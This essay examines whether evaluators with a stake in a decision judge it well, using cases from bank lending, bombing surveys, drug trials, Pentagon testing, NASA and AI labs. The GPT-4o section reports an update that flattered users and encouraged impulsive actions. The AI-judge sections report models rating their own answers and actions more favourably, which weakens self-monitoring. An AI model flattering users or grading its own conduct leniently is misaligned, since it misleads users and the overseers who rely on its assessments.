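### When a bad rating brings in the reviewers

*Banking on Commitment* (McNamara, Moon and Bromiley, 2002) studied commercial lending where the organisation intervened when a borrower's risk rating got worse. An officer's rating could therefore trigger intervention, whereas the three-year date at the Argentine bank approached regardless of what the officer reported. Closer monitoring and new decision-makers reduced escalation of commitment. But some officers resisted downgrading borrowers when a downgrade would bring intervention, and increased their commitment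 to those borrowers. McNamara, Moon and Bromiley call this "intervention avoidance".

When a bad rating triggers a review, a loan officer can put off the review by giving a better rating, so the borrowers who most need a second opinion may be the ones who don't get one. An officer can't put off a review scheduled for a fixed date this way.

OpenAI's "High" level and Anthropic's "highly capable" label are triggers of this kind, and the people whose work would face more scrutiny help decide whether they apply to a model. Nobody has shown that an evaluator at either company lowered a rating for this reason, but the bank study is a reason to put at least some reviews on a fixed schedule.

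### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI had a warning before launch but gave more weight to other evidence. Lack of time was not the main problem with this update, although the company had squeezed the original model's safety tests into a week in 2024.

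In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reconstructed the decision for the New York Times from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers made many versions of the update and kept a handful with the highest scores for intelligence and safety. OpenAI then gave these to some users in an A/B test, which compares how different groups respond to different versions. Users preferred the answers from one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back the next day.

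The other check was a "vibe check", in which experienced staff talk to the model and judge how it behaves. The Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH was too eager to keep conversations going and to praise the user. Three employees told the reporters that the team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI writes in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that some testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never became a formal finding.

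OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process, although its published guidelines discouraged the behaviour and its rival Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022. The OpenAI safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. The company therefore had to weigh favourable numbers against its testers' unease, and it relied on the numbers. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, oversaw the update, but neither account names the person who made the final decision. OpenAI writes only that "we decided to launch the model", and describes this as "the wrong call".

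The user data was weaker evidence than it looked. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals used to train the model, and it believes this helped weaken the signal that had limited sycophancy. The A/B test then measured users' approval again. A model that has learned to please people will do well on such a test whether it has become more useful or merely more flattering. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a forum post, quotes OpenAI's first statement, in which the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

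It is harder to say whether a stake in the outcome biased the decision. The rate at which people returned to ChatGPT had become an important measure for the product team, so the numbers in HH's favour were also the numbers the business wanted. But a reviewer with no interest in growth might still have trusted measured preferences over a few colleagues' impressions. OpenAI also reversed the decision quickly, which suggests it was not determined to defend it. It finished the rollout on Friday 25 April, changed the model's instructions late on Sunday and began a full rollback on Monday.

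The rollback only partly fixed the problem. OpenAI went back to the March version because it wanted to keep that version's gains in maths, science and coding, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it had also been too sycophantic.

OpenAI then changed its launch process in several ways:

- Problems such as deception, hallucination (made-up facts) and unsuitable personality can now block a launch, even when the only evidence is testers' judgement and the A/B results look good.
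- Sycophancy tests are part of the process, and hands-on testing counts for more in the final decision.
- Some updates go first to volunteers who agree to give feedback.
- The company announces even subtle updates and explains their known limitations.

The first change would have given the Model Behavior team's doubts formal standing in April. But OpenAI did not announce changing who makes the final decision, so uneasy testers still have to persuade people who may want the launch. Those people also still had an interest in growth. In October 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, Turley told employees that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

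### AI models as judges of their own kind

Because people can't read thousands of model answers, developers increasingly use other AI models to grade them. A grading model doesn't receive a bonus that depends on the launch, but it can still be biased if it gives higher marks to text like its own.

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, tested this on medical advice with eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Qwen family. Every model answered 620 questions from practising doctors, and every model then ranked all eight answers to each question without being told who had written them. A model that ranks itself first may simply have written the best answer. To allow for this, the researchers compared the rank that a model gave its own answer with the average rank that the seven other models gave the same answer:

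self-preference = average rank from the other judges − rank from the answer's own author

All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other seven did, by 1.22 places on average. The bias persisted without a scoring guide, and naming each answer's author reduced it by only about 0.09 places. It was smaller in simulated patient consultations, at between 0.53 and 0.62 places. The comparison assumes that the other seven models are a fair standard. One of them came from the same developer as the author, so the true bias could be higher if models also favour answers from their developer's other models.

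Using another model from the same developer as the judge may not remove this bias. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) studied four families of openly available models, with no judge grading its own text. A candidate won 6.7 percentage points more support from a judge in its own family than from the other judges. The gap ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points across the four families, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for human opinions of the answers.

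Comparing a judge's support for its own model family with its support for other candidates is a misleading measure of bias, because the family may be stronger or weaker than the others. By this measure, the judge from Qwen, the strongest family in the study, looked heavily biased, at 16 points, while the judge from Yi, the weakest, looked fair. Comparing different judges on the same candidate showed that the Qwen and Yi judges each favoured their own family by 7.6 points. An auditor using the first method would have overstated the Qwen judge's bias and missed the Yi judge's.

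Familiarity seems to be part of the cause. Text from a judge's own family was more predictable to that judge, and controlling for predictability reduced the estimated family effect by 61%. The researchers do not claim that predictability causes the bias.

A judge from an unrelated family avoids this favouritism, but it will favour models from its own family if they are among the candidates. A panel with one judge from each of four families spreads the advantage across the candidates. Each candidate then has one judge in four from its own family, which raises its average by a quarter of the lift, or about 0.9 to 2.1 points. In the study, other panels changed 18.5% of the results compared with a balanced panel, and swapping the order of the answers changed the winner in 55% of comparisons. The models were several generations old, and newer ones may be more consistent.

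Other recent studies have found less favouritism, or none:

- *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that Gemma and Llama judges slightly favoured their own families, by 3.8% and 2.6%, while a Qwen judge was 2.8% harsher on its own.
- *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no significant family preference in any of three families after subtracting human ratings of the same answers.
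- *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, found no strong sign that judges reported fewer failures for their own family.

The last of these is the closest to a safety evaluation, but it compared failure rates without the controls that Awuni and colleagues used. The size of the bias evidently depends on the task and the models, so a developer that relies on an AI judge needs to measure that judge's bias.

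Bias can also affect safety monitoring, since a developer may ask a model to check actions it has just taken. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) reports that models rate their own actions as safer and more correct than identical actions not attributed to them in the conversation. The effect is strongest when the model acts and rates the action in the same turn. It is often much weaker when the model rates actions taken elsewhere, which is how developers may test a monitor before using it. A monitor could therefore be more lenient in use than it was in testing. Checking the actions in a new conversation should remove the clue about who took them, but some bias may remain, since the judges in the medical study favoured their own answers without being told which ones they had written.

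## Evidence from bombing targets, drug targets and weapons procurement

Outsiders have rarely been able to compare the outcome of deploying an AI model with what its developer expected. Wartime bombing, drug development and weapons procurement have longer records of groups that chose a target or weapon, judged their own choice and later faced evidence from people who had no part in it.

### How American planners chose ball bearings

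In December 1942 General Henry Arnold, who commanded the US Army Air Forces, ordered a study of how quickly bombing could weaken Germany enough for an invasion. The study group, later known as the Committee of Operations Analysts, belonged to Arnold's own headquarters. Its members included officers and prominent civilians such as the lawyer Elihu Root Jr., the historian Edward Earle and the banker Thomas Lamont. According to the official air force history, *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, no member specialised in industrial engineering or management.

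For each industry, the committee sensibly tried to establish Germany's minimum needs, production capacity, stocks and substitutes, and how long a loss would take to affect the front line. But it relied heavily on American factories as a guide, assuming that industry in one advanced country works much like industry in another.

On 8 March 1943, after studying nineteen industries, the committee listed aircraft factories first and ball-bearing factories second. Bearings let moving parts turn with little friction, so nearly every fast machine needs them. Factories around the Bavarian town of Schweinfurt made about half of Germany's supply. The committee believed the Germans had no stockpile of bearings and could not practically build one. It could not predict accurately when an attack would take effect, but expected the effect to begin within a month.

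In May, American and British commanders approved the *Plan for Combined Bomber Offensive from the United Kingdom* (Combined Chiefs of Staff, 1943). According to the plan, destroying the selected targets would eliminate 76% of German ball-bearing production, with "immediate and critical repercussions" for the output of tanks, aircraft and artillery. The committee had expected no immediate effect on the front line. Its forecast was about weapons in use rather than weapons production, but a commander who read only the plan would have missed the committee's caution.

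The committee's ranking had also changed considerably in three months. Its *History of the Organization and Operations of the Committee of Operations Analysts* includes a tentative list from December 1942, with electric power in the top group and no separate entry for ball bearings. By March 1943, bearings were second and electric power was no longer a priority. After the war, American investigators concluded that any loss of electricity would have directly reduced essential war production. The committee was ranking nineteen industries using rough estimates, so the optimizer's curse would have made its top choices look better than they were even if every planner had been neutral.

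British experts reviewed the committee's report with officers of the Eighth Air Force, the American bomber force in Britain, and together they called it "eminently sound". Britain's Ministry of Economic Warfare disputed some of the findings on other industries but largely agreed about bearings. This weakens the idea that the committee's attachment to its own choice explains the error. However, the ministry had supplied some of the committee's data, so its agreement was not a fully independent check.

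The planners also had to estimate how many bombers each target would need. Of 20 missions the Eighth Air Force had flown between January and early April 1943, they classed 12 as highly effective. They used those 12 to set the standard that 100 bombers would do satisfactory damage within 1,000 feet of the aiming point. They then assumed that two thirds of future missions would succeed, although 12 out of 20 is 60%.

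Distance was a more serious problem than this slight rounding up. When the planners set their standard, the force was still too small for deep raids into Germany, so they were applying experience from nearer targets to factories beyond the range of escorting fighters. An AI developer extrapolates in a similar way if it tests a safeguard against amateurs and uses the results to predict how well the safeguard will withstand professionals.

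### The raids and the first damage reports

On 17 August 1943 the Eighth Air Force attacked Schweinfurt and an aircraft factory at Regensburg, losing 60 of the 376 bombers it sent. By September, bearing production at Schweinfurt had fallen to 35% of its earlier level. A second raid on Schweinfurt, on 14 October, caused more damage, but the Eighth Air Force lost another 60 or so bombers, about a fifth of those it sent.

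The commanders were delighted with the October results. Within three days, Brigadier General Frederick Anderson, who commanded the bombers and had helped draw up the plan, announced that the whole works was inactive and might eventually recover to 25% of its capacity, according to the Otago Daily Times' *Works Inactive* (1943). Arnold told reporters, "Now we have got Schweinfurt."

Wartime generals have reasons to sound confident in public, so these remarks are poor evidence of what they believed. The intelligence estimate is better evidence. Allied interpreters judged that Germany had lost more than half its capacity to make bearings, but *The Army Air Forces in World War II* puts the machine damage from the October raid at only 10%. Aerial photographs showed wrecked buildings, but the machines inside often survived.

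In November 1943 analysts at Britain's Ministry of Home Security, who had taken no part in the raid, wrote that the plants were ready for "practically immediate re-attack". Their assessment was more accurate than the American commanders' had been. But they had also had five more weeks to watch the Germans make repairs, so their lack of involvement in the raid may not explain why they were more accurate.

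The Eighth Air Force did not return to Schweinfurt for four months, partly because of overconfidence about the damage but mainly because of its losses, the lack of long-range escorts and, later, bad weather. It might not have returned sooner even with a perfectly accurate damage report.

Allied intelligence sometimes underestimated the damage from Allied bombing. After a raid on a Norwegian metal and nitrate works in July, it counted 50 direct hits when there had been 151. It also underestimated the tyre production that Germany lost in an attack on Hanover. The Schweinfurt estimate could therefore be an ordinary mistake, made larger by the difficulty of seeing damage under a roof.

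Claims about German fighters show a more consistent error. The table compares the number of fighters American crews claimed to have destroyed in four October battles with the combat losses in German records.

| Date in October 1943 | Claimed by American crews | Combat losses in German records |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 167 | 33 |
| 9 | 122 | 14 |
| 10 | 204 | 22 |
| 14 | 186 | 38 |

Over the four days the crews claimed more than six times as many fighters as the Germans recorded losing in combat. Even with the losses that the Germans attributed to other causes included, the claims were still more than five times the total. Several gunners firing at the same aircraft could each sincerely report it as their own, so the count could be inflated without anyone lying. The planners considered wearing down the German fighter force essential to the offensive, so the inflated count made a week of very heavy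 losses look more productive than it was.

### What the investigators found in Germany

In November 1944 the US secretary of war set up the United States Strategic Bombing Survey, under civilian directors, to study the bombing campaign. Its staff followed the Allied armies into Germany, inspected several hundred plants, cities and areas, collected company and government records, and questioned surviving officials. The survey's *Summary Report* (1945) found "no evidence" that the attacks on ball-bearing plants had any measurable effect on essential war production.

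By autumn 1944 bearing production had returned to its pre-raid level. The Germans had substantial stocks. They also redesigned equipment to use other types of bearing, spread production across more sites and gave the industry unlimited priority for workers and materials. The Committee of Operations Analysts had asked about both stocks and substitutes, but its answers were wrong.

This does not prove that bearings were a bad target. The committee had written of the "continued neutralization" of its targets, meaning bombers would have to keep returning. The survey's investigators thought prompt further attacks might have made the shortage critical. Two raids in 1943 were therefore a fair test of the claim that the job was done, but not of the original forecast.

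The committee had ranked oil below bearings, but the later campaign against synthetic oil shows how much persistence mattered. Repair crews had the large plant at Leuna partly working again about ten days after the first attack. Bombers attacked it 22 times in all, and its output averaged 9% of capacity from the first raid to the end of the war.

The survey's candour about ball bearings may not be due only to its civilian leadership, because its investigators also had the factories' own records, which nobody on the Allied side had in 1943. An independent panel in London that October would have had the same photographs as the air force. The case shows that people close to a decision can badly misjudge its results, but not how much of the later improvement came from independence and how much from access to records.

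### Who wrote the survey's questions

The survey was less independent than its civilian directors made it appear. In *Investigating Oneself*, Gentile (2000) argues that air force officers had settled much of its approach before the directors began work. In 1943 Arnold had asked a group of eminent historians whether bombing could force Germany out of the war early in 1944. They said it could not, and suggested civilian morale as the most promising target, contrary to the American doctrine of attacking industry. One general complained of "a cold, factual, unimaginative report by professional historians".

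The air force chose industrialists, economists and technical experts for posts on the bombing survey. According to Gentile, its officers also designed the survey's divisions and questions around their own doctrine. For example, the investigators studied German morale mainly for its effect on workers' productivity. The survey later called Allied air power "decisive" in western Europe, and the air force used the survey's reports in its campaign to become a separate service, which it did in 1947.

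The ball-bearing finding counts against the strongest form of this argument, because a survey that the air force fully controlled would probably not have published it. One of the survey's economists recalls in American Heritage's *Bombs Away* that the air force thought such findings "deeply inimical" to its mission. They came out after an acrimonious argument, and the air force then ignored them. David MacIsaac, whose 1976 book was the first about the survey, accepted that its civilian leadership had made it impartial. Gentile disagrees, but he was an army officer, and the army competes with the air force for money.

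These accounts are consistent if the air force could influence what the investigators asked and how the directors summed up, but not what the investigators found in a factory's production records. An AI company could similarly influence outside evaluators by deciding which dangers they test for and who writes the overall conclusion, even if the evaluators report every test honestly.

For the Pacific, President Truman required the survey to cover naval air attacks too and to report to the navy as well as the war department. An air force general and an admiral each pressed for conclusions that favoured their own service. The summary report went through at least five revisions. Adding a rival service brought a second set of objections but did not make the survey neutral, since the published version still strongly favoured the air force.

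The air force could also decide whether to commission a large study. It commissioned none on this scale after Korea or Vietnam, which did not fit its ideas about strategic bombing. After the 1991 Gulf War, which airmen regarded as a great success, the secretary of the air force appointed Eliot Cohen, a professor of strategic studies, to lead a new survey. Gentile considers that survey more independent than the first, because its analysts led the airmen towards their conclusions rather than the reverse. But anyone who judges air power from the big civilian-led studies is using a sample from which the air force left out its least satisfying wars.

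### Companies with only one drug

Drug companies must repeatedly decide whether to abandon a drug. A drug normally goes through three phases of human trials before the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) considers approving it. Phase I mainly checks safety and dose, phase II looks for early signs that the drug works, and phase III tests it in many more patients. After each phase, managers who have backed the drug help decide whether the results justify another trial.

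*Organizational Scope and Investment* (Guedj and Scharfstein, 2004) compared 235 cancer drugs that entered trials between 1990 and 2002, some from large, established companies and others from smaller ones that had not yet successfully developed a drug. The smaller companies were more likely to move a drug from phase I to phase II, but their phase II results were much less promising, and fewer of their phase II drugs went on to phase III or won FDA approval. The pattern was stronger among small companies with large cash reserves.

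Guedj and Scharfstein conclude that managers with only one viable drug were reluctant to abandon it, even when stopping would have been better for shareholders. Managers at the established companies had other drugs to turn to. This reluctance resembles escalation, but the managers may have been protecting their future more than defending their past choices, because their company might not have survived without the drug.

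A low success rate can mean either that managers were too lenient or that they started with worse drugs. An invented example shows how to tell these explanations apart. Each company starts with 100 drugs, of which 20 work in the good pool and 10 work in the poor pool. A strict company advances 80% of the drugs that work and 30% of those that don't.

| Company | Drugs advanced | Advanced drugs that work | Success rate |
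|---|---|---|---|
| Good pool, strict standard | 40 | 16 | 40% |
| Good pool, lenient standard | 70 | 19 | 27% |
| Poor pool, strict standard | 35 | 8 | 23% |

Lenient standards and weak drug candidates both lower the success rate, but only lenient standards raise the number of drugs advanced. The small companies in the study advanced more drugs and had weaker results afterwards, which suggests that their standards were lower.

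The lenient company in the table also finds three working drugs that the strict one discards, though it runs 30 more trials to do so. Whether its leniency is a mistake depends on what the trials cost and what the drugs are worth. Success rate is therefore a poor target for managers, because they can raise it by dropping every drug they have any doubt about.

Small companies may also have reasons other than biased judgement for applying a lower standard. An established company that stops one drug can spend the money on another, but a small company may have nothing better to spend it on, and its investors may have bought shares as a bet on that one drug. The finding about cash gives some support to a conflict of interest, because a company with plenty of money doesn't have to persuade new investors before starting the next trial. But cash also makes another trial affordable, so this evidence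 isn't decisive.

Selection complicates any comparison of this kind. *A Breath of Fresh Air?*, a study of more than 3,000 drug projects, points out that companies choose which compounds to test partly for commercial reasons, such as the expected profitability of the market. A company pursuing a very profitable market might reasonably accept a lower chance of success, and its record would then look worse than that of a company with the same skill and judgement in a less profitable market.

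Later trials and the FDA exposed the weak drugs, but only after the companies had paid for more research and patients had taken part in it. None of this directly tests separation, because the established companies had not necessarily given the decision to independent evaluators. Their managers had less to lose from stopping any one drug. For an AI developer, this suggests that a team with several acceptable candidates will find it easier to reject one than a team whose whole year depends on a single model.

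A company could test separation more directly by handing the decision to another team and comparing success rates before and after. The comparison could mislead if the company made the change because of a run of failures. Suppose one drug in ten succeeds, and the company changes its procedure after 20 failures in a row. Such a run would happen 12% of the time even if nothing were wrong, and the next 20 drugs would include two successes on average without any change. An AI developer that reforms its launch process after a bad release will have the same difficulty judging whether the reform worked.

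### The Pentagon's independent testing office

The American armed services develop and test weapons that they also want to put into use. In 1983 Congress created a separate testing office, the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, to advise the defence secretary (MeriTalk, *DoD Downsizing Operational Test and Evaluation Office*). It oversees tests of whether weapons work for troops in realistic conditions. According to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025), Congress acted because of concerns that the services were not testing weapons adequately and that Congress was not getting the information it needed.

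This separation is only partial, because the services still conduct the tests while the office oversees them and gives a second opinion. The office can draw on the services' technical knowledge without building its own test ranges, but it depends on them for much of its evidence.

In 2009 Congress applied a similar idea to weapons costs by creating a Director of Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation, whose office makes its own estimates for major weapons. A military service that wants a weapon has a reason to believe it will be cheap. Even without that bias, the proposal with the lowest estimate tends to cost more than estimated, an effect called the optimizer's curse. A separate estimate can help with both problems.

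#### The cuts of 2025

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the testing office to cut its staff by about half. DefenseScoop reported that the office had 94 staff (82 civilian and 12 military) and that the order would leave 30 civilian and 15 military posts. The order also ended the office's contractor support, according to the Stimson Center's *Gutting Military Testing Office May Be the Deadliest Move Yet*.

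Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave speed and cost as his reasons for reorganising the Pentagon's testing office. According to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025), he wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that affected how quickly and effectively the Pentagon could deploy the best weapons. He put the savings at more than $300 million a year. He named Carroll Quade, then the navy's deputy for test and evaluation, to run the office and oversee its reorganisation. Quade knew the work well, but came from one of the services whose testing the office oversees.

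Warren wrote to Hegseth that halving the staff of the Pentagon's testing-oversight office would lead to service members' deaths and waste taxpayers' money. The Stimson Center argued that faulty weapons would eventually cost much more than any savings from the cut. Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office* (2025) reported that former officials were less alarmed. They thought the quality of the office's second opinions might fall, but safety might not suffer.

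The complaint that testing delays deployment is hard to assess from a programme's timetable. Suppose a test reveals that a radar fails in heavy rain, and the repair takes six months. The delay appears in the timetable after the test, but the fault caused it, and without the test the troops would have found the fault themselves. A fair measure of the delay caused by oversight would count only the time testers spent without learning anything useful, and compare that time with the faults they caught.

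#### The office since the cuts

The Pentagon has reversed some of the cuts. *Weapon Systems Testing* (June 2026), a review by the GAO, which audits the government for Congress, gives the number of authorised civilian posts on three dates.

| Part of the office | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
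| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The January total was 50% higher than in June 2025, but still only about half the total before the order. Cyber assessment had regained nearly all its posts, while the land warfare group still had barely a quarter of its posts.

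The number of weapons programmes the office oversees also fell, from 265 in the 2024 fiscal year to 173 in 2025. GAO found that several factors contributed, so the staff cuts do not explain the whole drop. Even with the shorter list, there were about 3.8 programmes for each authorised civilian post in January, up from 3.0 before the cuts.

GAO leaves Congress with open questions, including whether the law should explicitly require oversight of classified programmes and of "middle tier" programmes, which fall outside the major programmes. Another is whether the director has enough authority over staffing to provide the oversight that Congress expects. The order to drop "non-statutory" work makes the first question pressing, because an office limited to legally required work will stop checking programmes that the law doesn't cover.

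Congress had given the testers independence from the services, but the defence secretary, who wanted faster deployment, could still halve their number. Evaluators at an AI company would be in a similar position if they had their own manager but the executive in charge of launches set their budget.

In all three fields, people with a stake in the choice could influence how thoroughly anyone looked for unfavourable evidence. Air force officers helped to frame the survey of their own campaign, managers of one-drug companies kept developing weak candidates, and the defence secretary cut back the office that checks the Pentagon's weapons. The bombing case shows most clearly that people expected too much, because German records contradicted specific forecasts and damage estimates. The drug study covers many more decisions, but the companies it compares also differed in other ways. The weapons case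 is the weakest evidence that separating evaluators from people with a stake in the decision improves judgement, because staff numbers and programme counts do not show whether the office's opinions led to better weapons.

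## Evidence from the Space Shuttle, the Boeing 737 MAX and a bank's risk model

At NASA, Boeing and the bank JPMorgan Chase, people responsible for schedules or profits also controlled much of the assessment of safety or risk. Each organisation had at least one nominally independent reviewer. Official investigators later obtained internal documents and questioned staff, so these cases show in some detail how such a reviewer can fail to influence decisions.

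Such inquiries start from a disaster and work backwards. If nine in ten risky projects pay their own safety staff, about nine in ten disasters will happen in such projects even if the arrangement makes no difference. An inquiry can trace how the arrangement affected one decision, but showing that it raises the risk requires a comparison with organisations that avoided disaster. Only the Shuttle inquiry made much of an attempt at that comparison.

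### Columbia and the foam

The Space Shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), a piece of insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank about 82 seconds after launch and made a hole in the heat protection on the left wing. During re-entry, hot air entered through the hole and melted the wing's aluminium structure. The board gave NASA's organisation as much weight as the foam in explaining the accident.

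Foam had been hitting Shuttles for 22 years, and managers had come to see it as a maintenance problem. In October 2002, two flights before Columbia's, a piece from the same part of the tank struck a booster rocket. NASA launched the next Shuttle without a convincing explanation. After that flight landed safely, the review before Columbia's launch did not discuss the strike. The manager who chaired the mission management team during Columbia's flight looked up the earlier reasoning and called it "lousy" in an email.

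Engineers asked for pictures of Columbia's wing to find out how badly the foam had damaged it, but programme managers refused. The engineers then had to prove that the crew was in danger without the pictures that could have shown it. They relied on a computer model meant for debris about 400 times smaller. Their first briefing took 40 minutes, but it became a three-minute item at the management team's meeting. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the safety staff on the debris team and the management team were largely silent.

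### Who could waive a requirement

The Shuttle programme controlled its own schedule, cost, safety, technical requirements and waivers. A waiver is permission to fly with a part that does not meet a requirement. NASA's list of critical items included 4,222 parts whose failure would destroy the Shuttle and kill its crew. Of these, 3,233 (77%) had waivers, and more than a third of those waivers had gone ten years without review. Many were probably reasonable, since NASA granted them when it could not redesign or replace a part. But the programme that granted them also had to keep flights on schedule. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," Stephen Turcotte, a member of the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, said in a FlightGlobal article by Warwick.

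NASA also had a safety office at headquarters, which screened the preparations for each flight and signed the certificate of readiness. Safety staff at NASA's field centres did most of the safety work, which programmes "bought" from them, so a programme short of money could buy less checking. At the Johnson Space Center in Houston, one official held four roles across the centre, the programme and headquarters. The official organised the safety review before each launch for headquarters and also advised the programme's safety manager, so the review covered the official's own work.

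The safety staff also could not carry out detailed analyses of their own, so the engineers they faced in meetings almost always had more information. A safety officer who doubted the foam calculation had no alternative calculation to offer. An AI evaluator who had a separate manager but no computing time or access to the model would have the same problem.

Reviewers had been warning NASA about this for 17 years:

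| Year | Reviewer | Finding or advice | What NASA did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Rogers Commission, after the loss of the Shuttle Challenger | Create a safety office with direct authority, independent of the programmes | Created the office but gave it no direct authority, and left safety work dependent on programmes and centres for money |
| 1990 | General Accounting Office (GAO) | Safety offices at the centres got most of their money from the activities they oversaw | Did not centralise the funding |
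| 1999 | Shuttle Independent Assessment Team | Safety staff were not independent enough, and the programme treated past success as a reason to accept more risk | Set up another team to plan improvements, but the communication problems persisted |
| 2002 | Task force supported by the RAND Corporation | Give an independent safety function one of three "keys" needed for a launch | Had no such function when Columbia flew, months later |

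In 1996 the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which Congress had created after a fire killed three astronauts in 1967, examined a new contract that transferred much of the Shuttle's safety work to a private company. It concluded that the contract had not created unacceptable risks. The 1999 team's findings were much more worrying. The panel was independent, but it judged the contract while NASA was still introducing it, before the effects were visible.

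#### What the structure explains

Budget cuts and staff changes both contributed to the Columbia accident. Warwick reports that NASA's Shuttle budget and workforce fell by 40% in the 1990s. Boeing, a Shuttle contractor, had recently moved the debris analysis from California to Houston, and Columbia's flight was the first on which the Houston engineers worked without guidance from their more experienced colleagues. A separate safety office staffed by equally inexperienced analysts might have made the same mistake about the foam.

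The programme's control over its own safety judgements better explains the two management decisions, because it let managers launch after the October strike without a good reason and refuse the pictures. Someone outside the programme with power over either decision would at least have had to hear the argument, but might still have agreed with the managers, because after so many safe landings most people at NASA thought of foam as harmless.

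### The comparison with submarines and rockets

The board looked for organisations that faced similar dangers and had better results. The US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme had accumulated more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. Another Navy programme, SUBSAFE, protects submarines from flooding. In both programmes, the managers responsible for cost and schedule did not control the technical requirements or the money for enforcing them. A SUBSAFE manager who wanted to relax a requirement needed approval from both the organisation responsible for that requirement and the organisation that checked compliance.

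The Aerospace Corporation, a research centre that works for the government, independently verified that US Air Force rockets were ready for launch. The board reports a failure rate of 2.9% for rockets the corporation had verified and 14.6% for commercial rockets.

These comparisons support separation, but they don't isolate its effect. The Navy also gave its staff intensive training on past accidents and encouraged them to report bad news, and its reactor chief served for at least eight years. The Air Force may have used better-proven rockets than commercial customers did. The failure rates come from a briefing at an Aerospace Corporation forum, so the evaluator itself supplied the evidence that it was useful.

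The board recommended an independent technical authority, funded directly by headquarters, with no responsibility for schedule or cost. Only this authority would be able to waive technical standards. It would also verify that each Shuttle was ready for launch and decide what counted as an anomaly. The power to define anomalies would have mattered for the foam, because NASA entered a foam strike in its main problem database only if somebody had declared it an anomaly. The database therefore did not show how often foam came off. As with the bank ratings that triggered reviews, the people who would face extra scrutiny had helped decide whether it began.

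### How far NASA followed the advice

NASA at first followed most of the proposal. By 2005 it had made its chief engineer the technical authority, and the chief engineer delegated this authority to named experts called warrant holders. A common headquarters fund paid for their work, and they could not report to a programme manager. On matters of human safety their authority equalled the manager's, and disagreements went to headquarters. NASA departed from the board's plan mainly by giving the authority to individuals across the agency instead of building a new organisation.

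In 2006 Michael Griffin, NASA's new administrator, changed the system. NASA began to phase out the warrant holders and move their authority into the existing engineering departments, which answered to the directors of the field centres. Griffin kept three separate sign-offs before a flight:

- The technical authority certified that the requirements were good enough for safe operation.
- The programme manager certified that the programme had met them.
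- The safety office certified that the manager had complied.

The programme manager still could not change a safety requirement, and disputes could still reach the administrator. But engineers doing a project's technical work now shared authority over its requirements. NASA gained their knowledge of the hardware but gave up some of the separation the board had wanted. AI companies face the same trade-off when their evaluators work alongside the people building the models.

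The Shuttle flew 22 more times before it retired in 2011 and lost no more crews. This is weak evidence that the reforms worked. NASA had lost two Shuttles in 113 flights, and at that rate the chance of 22 safe flights in a row was about 68%. NASA also changed the fuel tank and began inspecting the heat shield in orbit, which could have made flights safer regardless of who granted the waivers.

### Starliner

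NASA's handling of Starliner, a later spacecraft built by Boeing, suggests that the old problem came back. In June 2024 two astronauts flew the capsule to the International Space Station for a test of one to two weeks. The propulsion system malfunctioned on the way, and the capsule temporarily lost some of its ability to manoeuvre. NASA eventually brought Starliner back empty, and the astronauts came home in a SpaceX capsule after 286 days.

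NASA published the investigators' report in February 2026 and acknowledged that it had let its programme goal of having two companies able to carry astronauts influence engineering and operational decisions. One employee told the investigators, "I stopped speaking up because I knew I would be dismissed" (Spaceflight Now, *Independent report sharply criticizes NASA management, Boeing for troubled Starliner flight*, 2026). NASA had also initially allowed the Commercial Crew Program, which oversaw Starliner, to investigate itself (Wattles, *NASA designates botched Boeing Starliner test flight a ‘Type A mishap’*, 2026). NASA's current administrator, Jared Isaacman, called that decision inconsistent with the agency's safety culture.

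This happened without anyone at the programme needing a financial stake. Wanting a second spacecraft was a sensible public goal, and people committed to it discounted colleagues who got in its way. The investigators also found hardware failures and gaps in the testing meant to qualify the capsule for flight, and engineers were still looking for the technical root causes when the report came out. The pressure was evidently strong enough to silence some staff, but it did not control every decision. NASA decided against putting the astronauts back in Starliner, although this embarrassed the programme and its contractor.

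The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel still reviews NASA. According to NASA, the panel's report for 2025 listed technical authority among the sources of the agency's biggest challenges, along with the workforce, budgets and the way NASA buys spacecraft.

### Boeing employees working for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve an airliner before it can carry passengers in the United States. Under Organization Designation Authorization, the FAA lets some Boeing employees do part of the certification work on its behalf. Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* describes the practice as nearly universal in aircraft manufacturing. The FAA can use people who already know the aircraft, without hiring and training its own experts on every part. But an employee who decides whether a design meets the rules is paid by the company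 that wants it approved.

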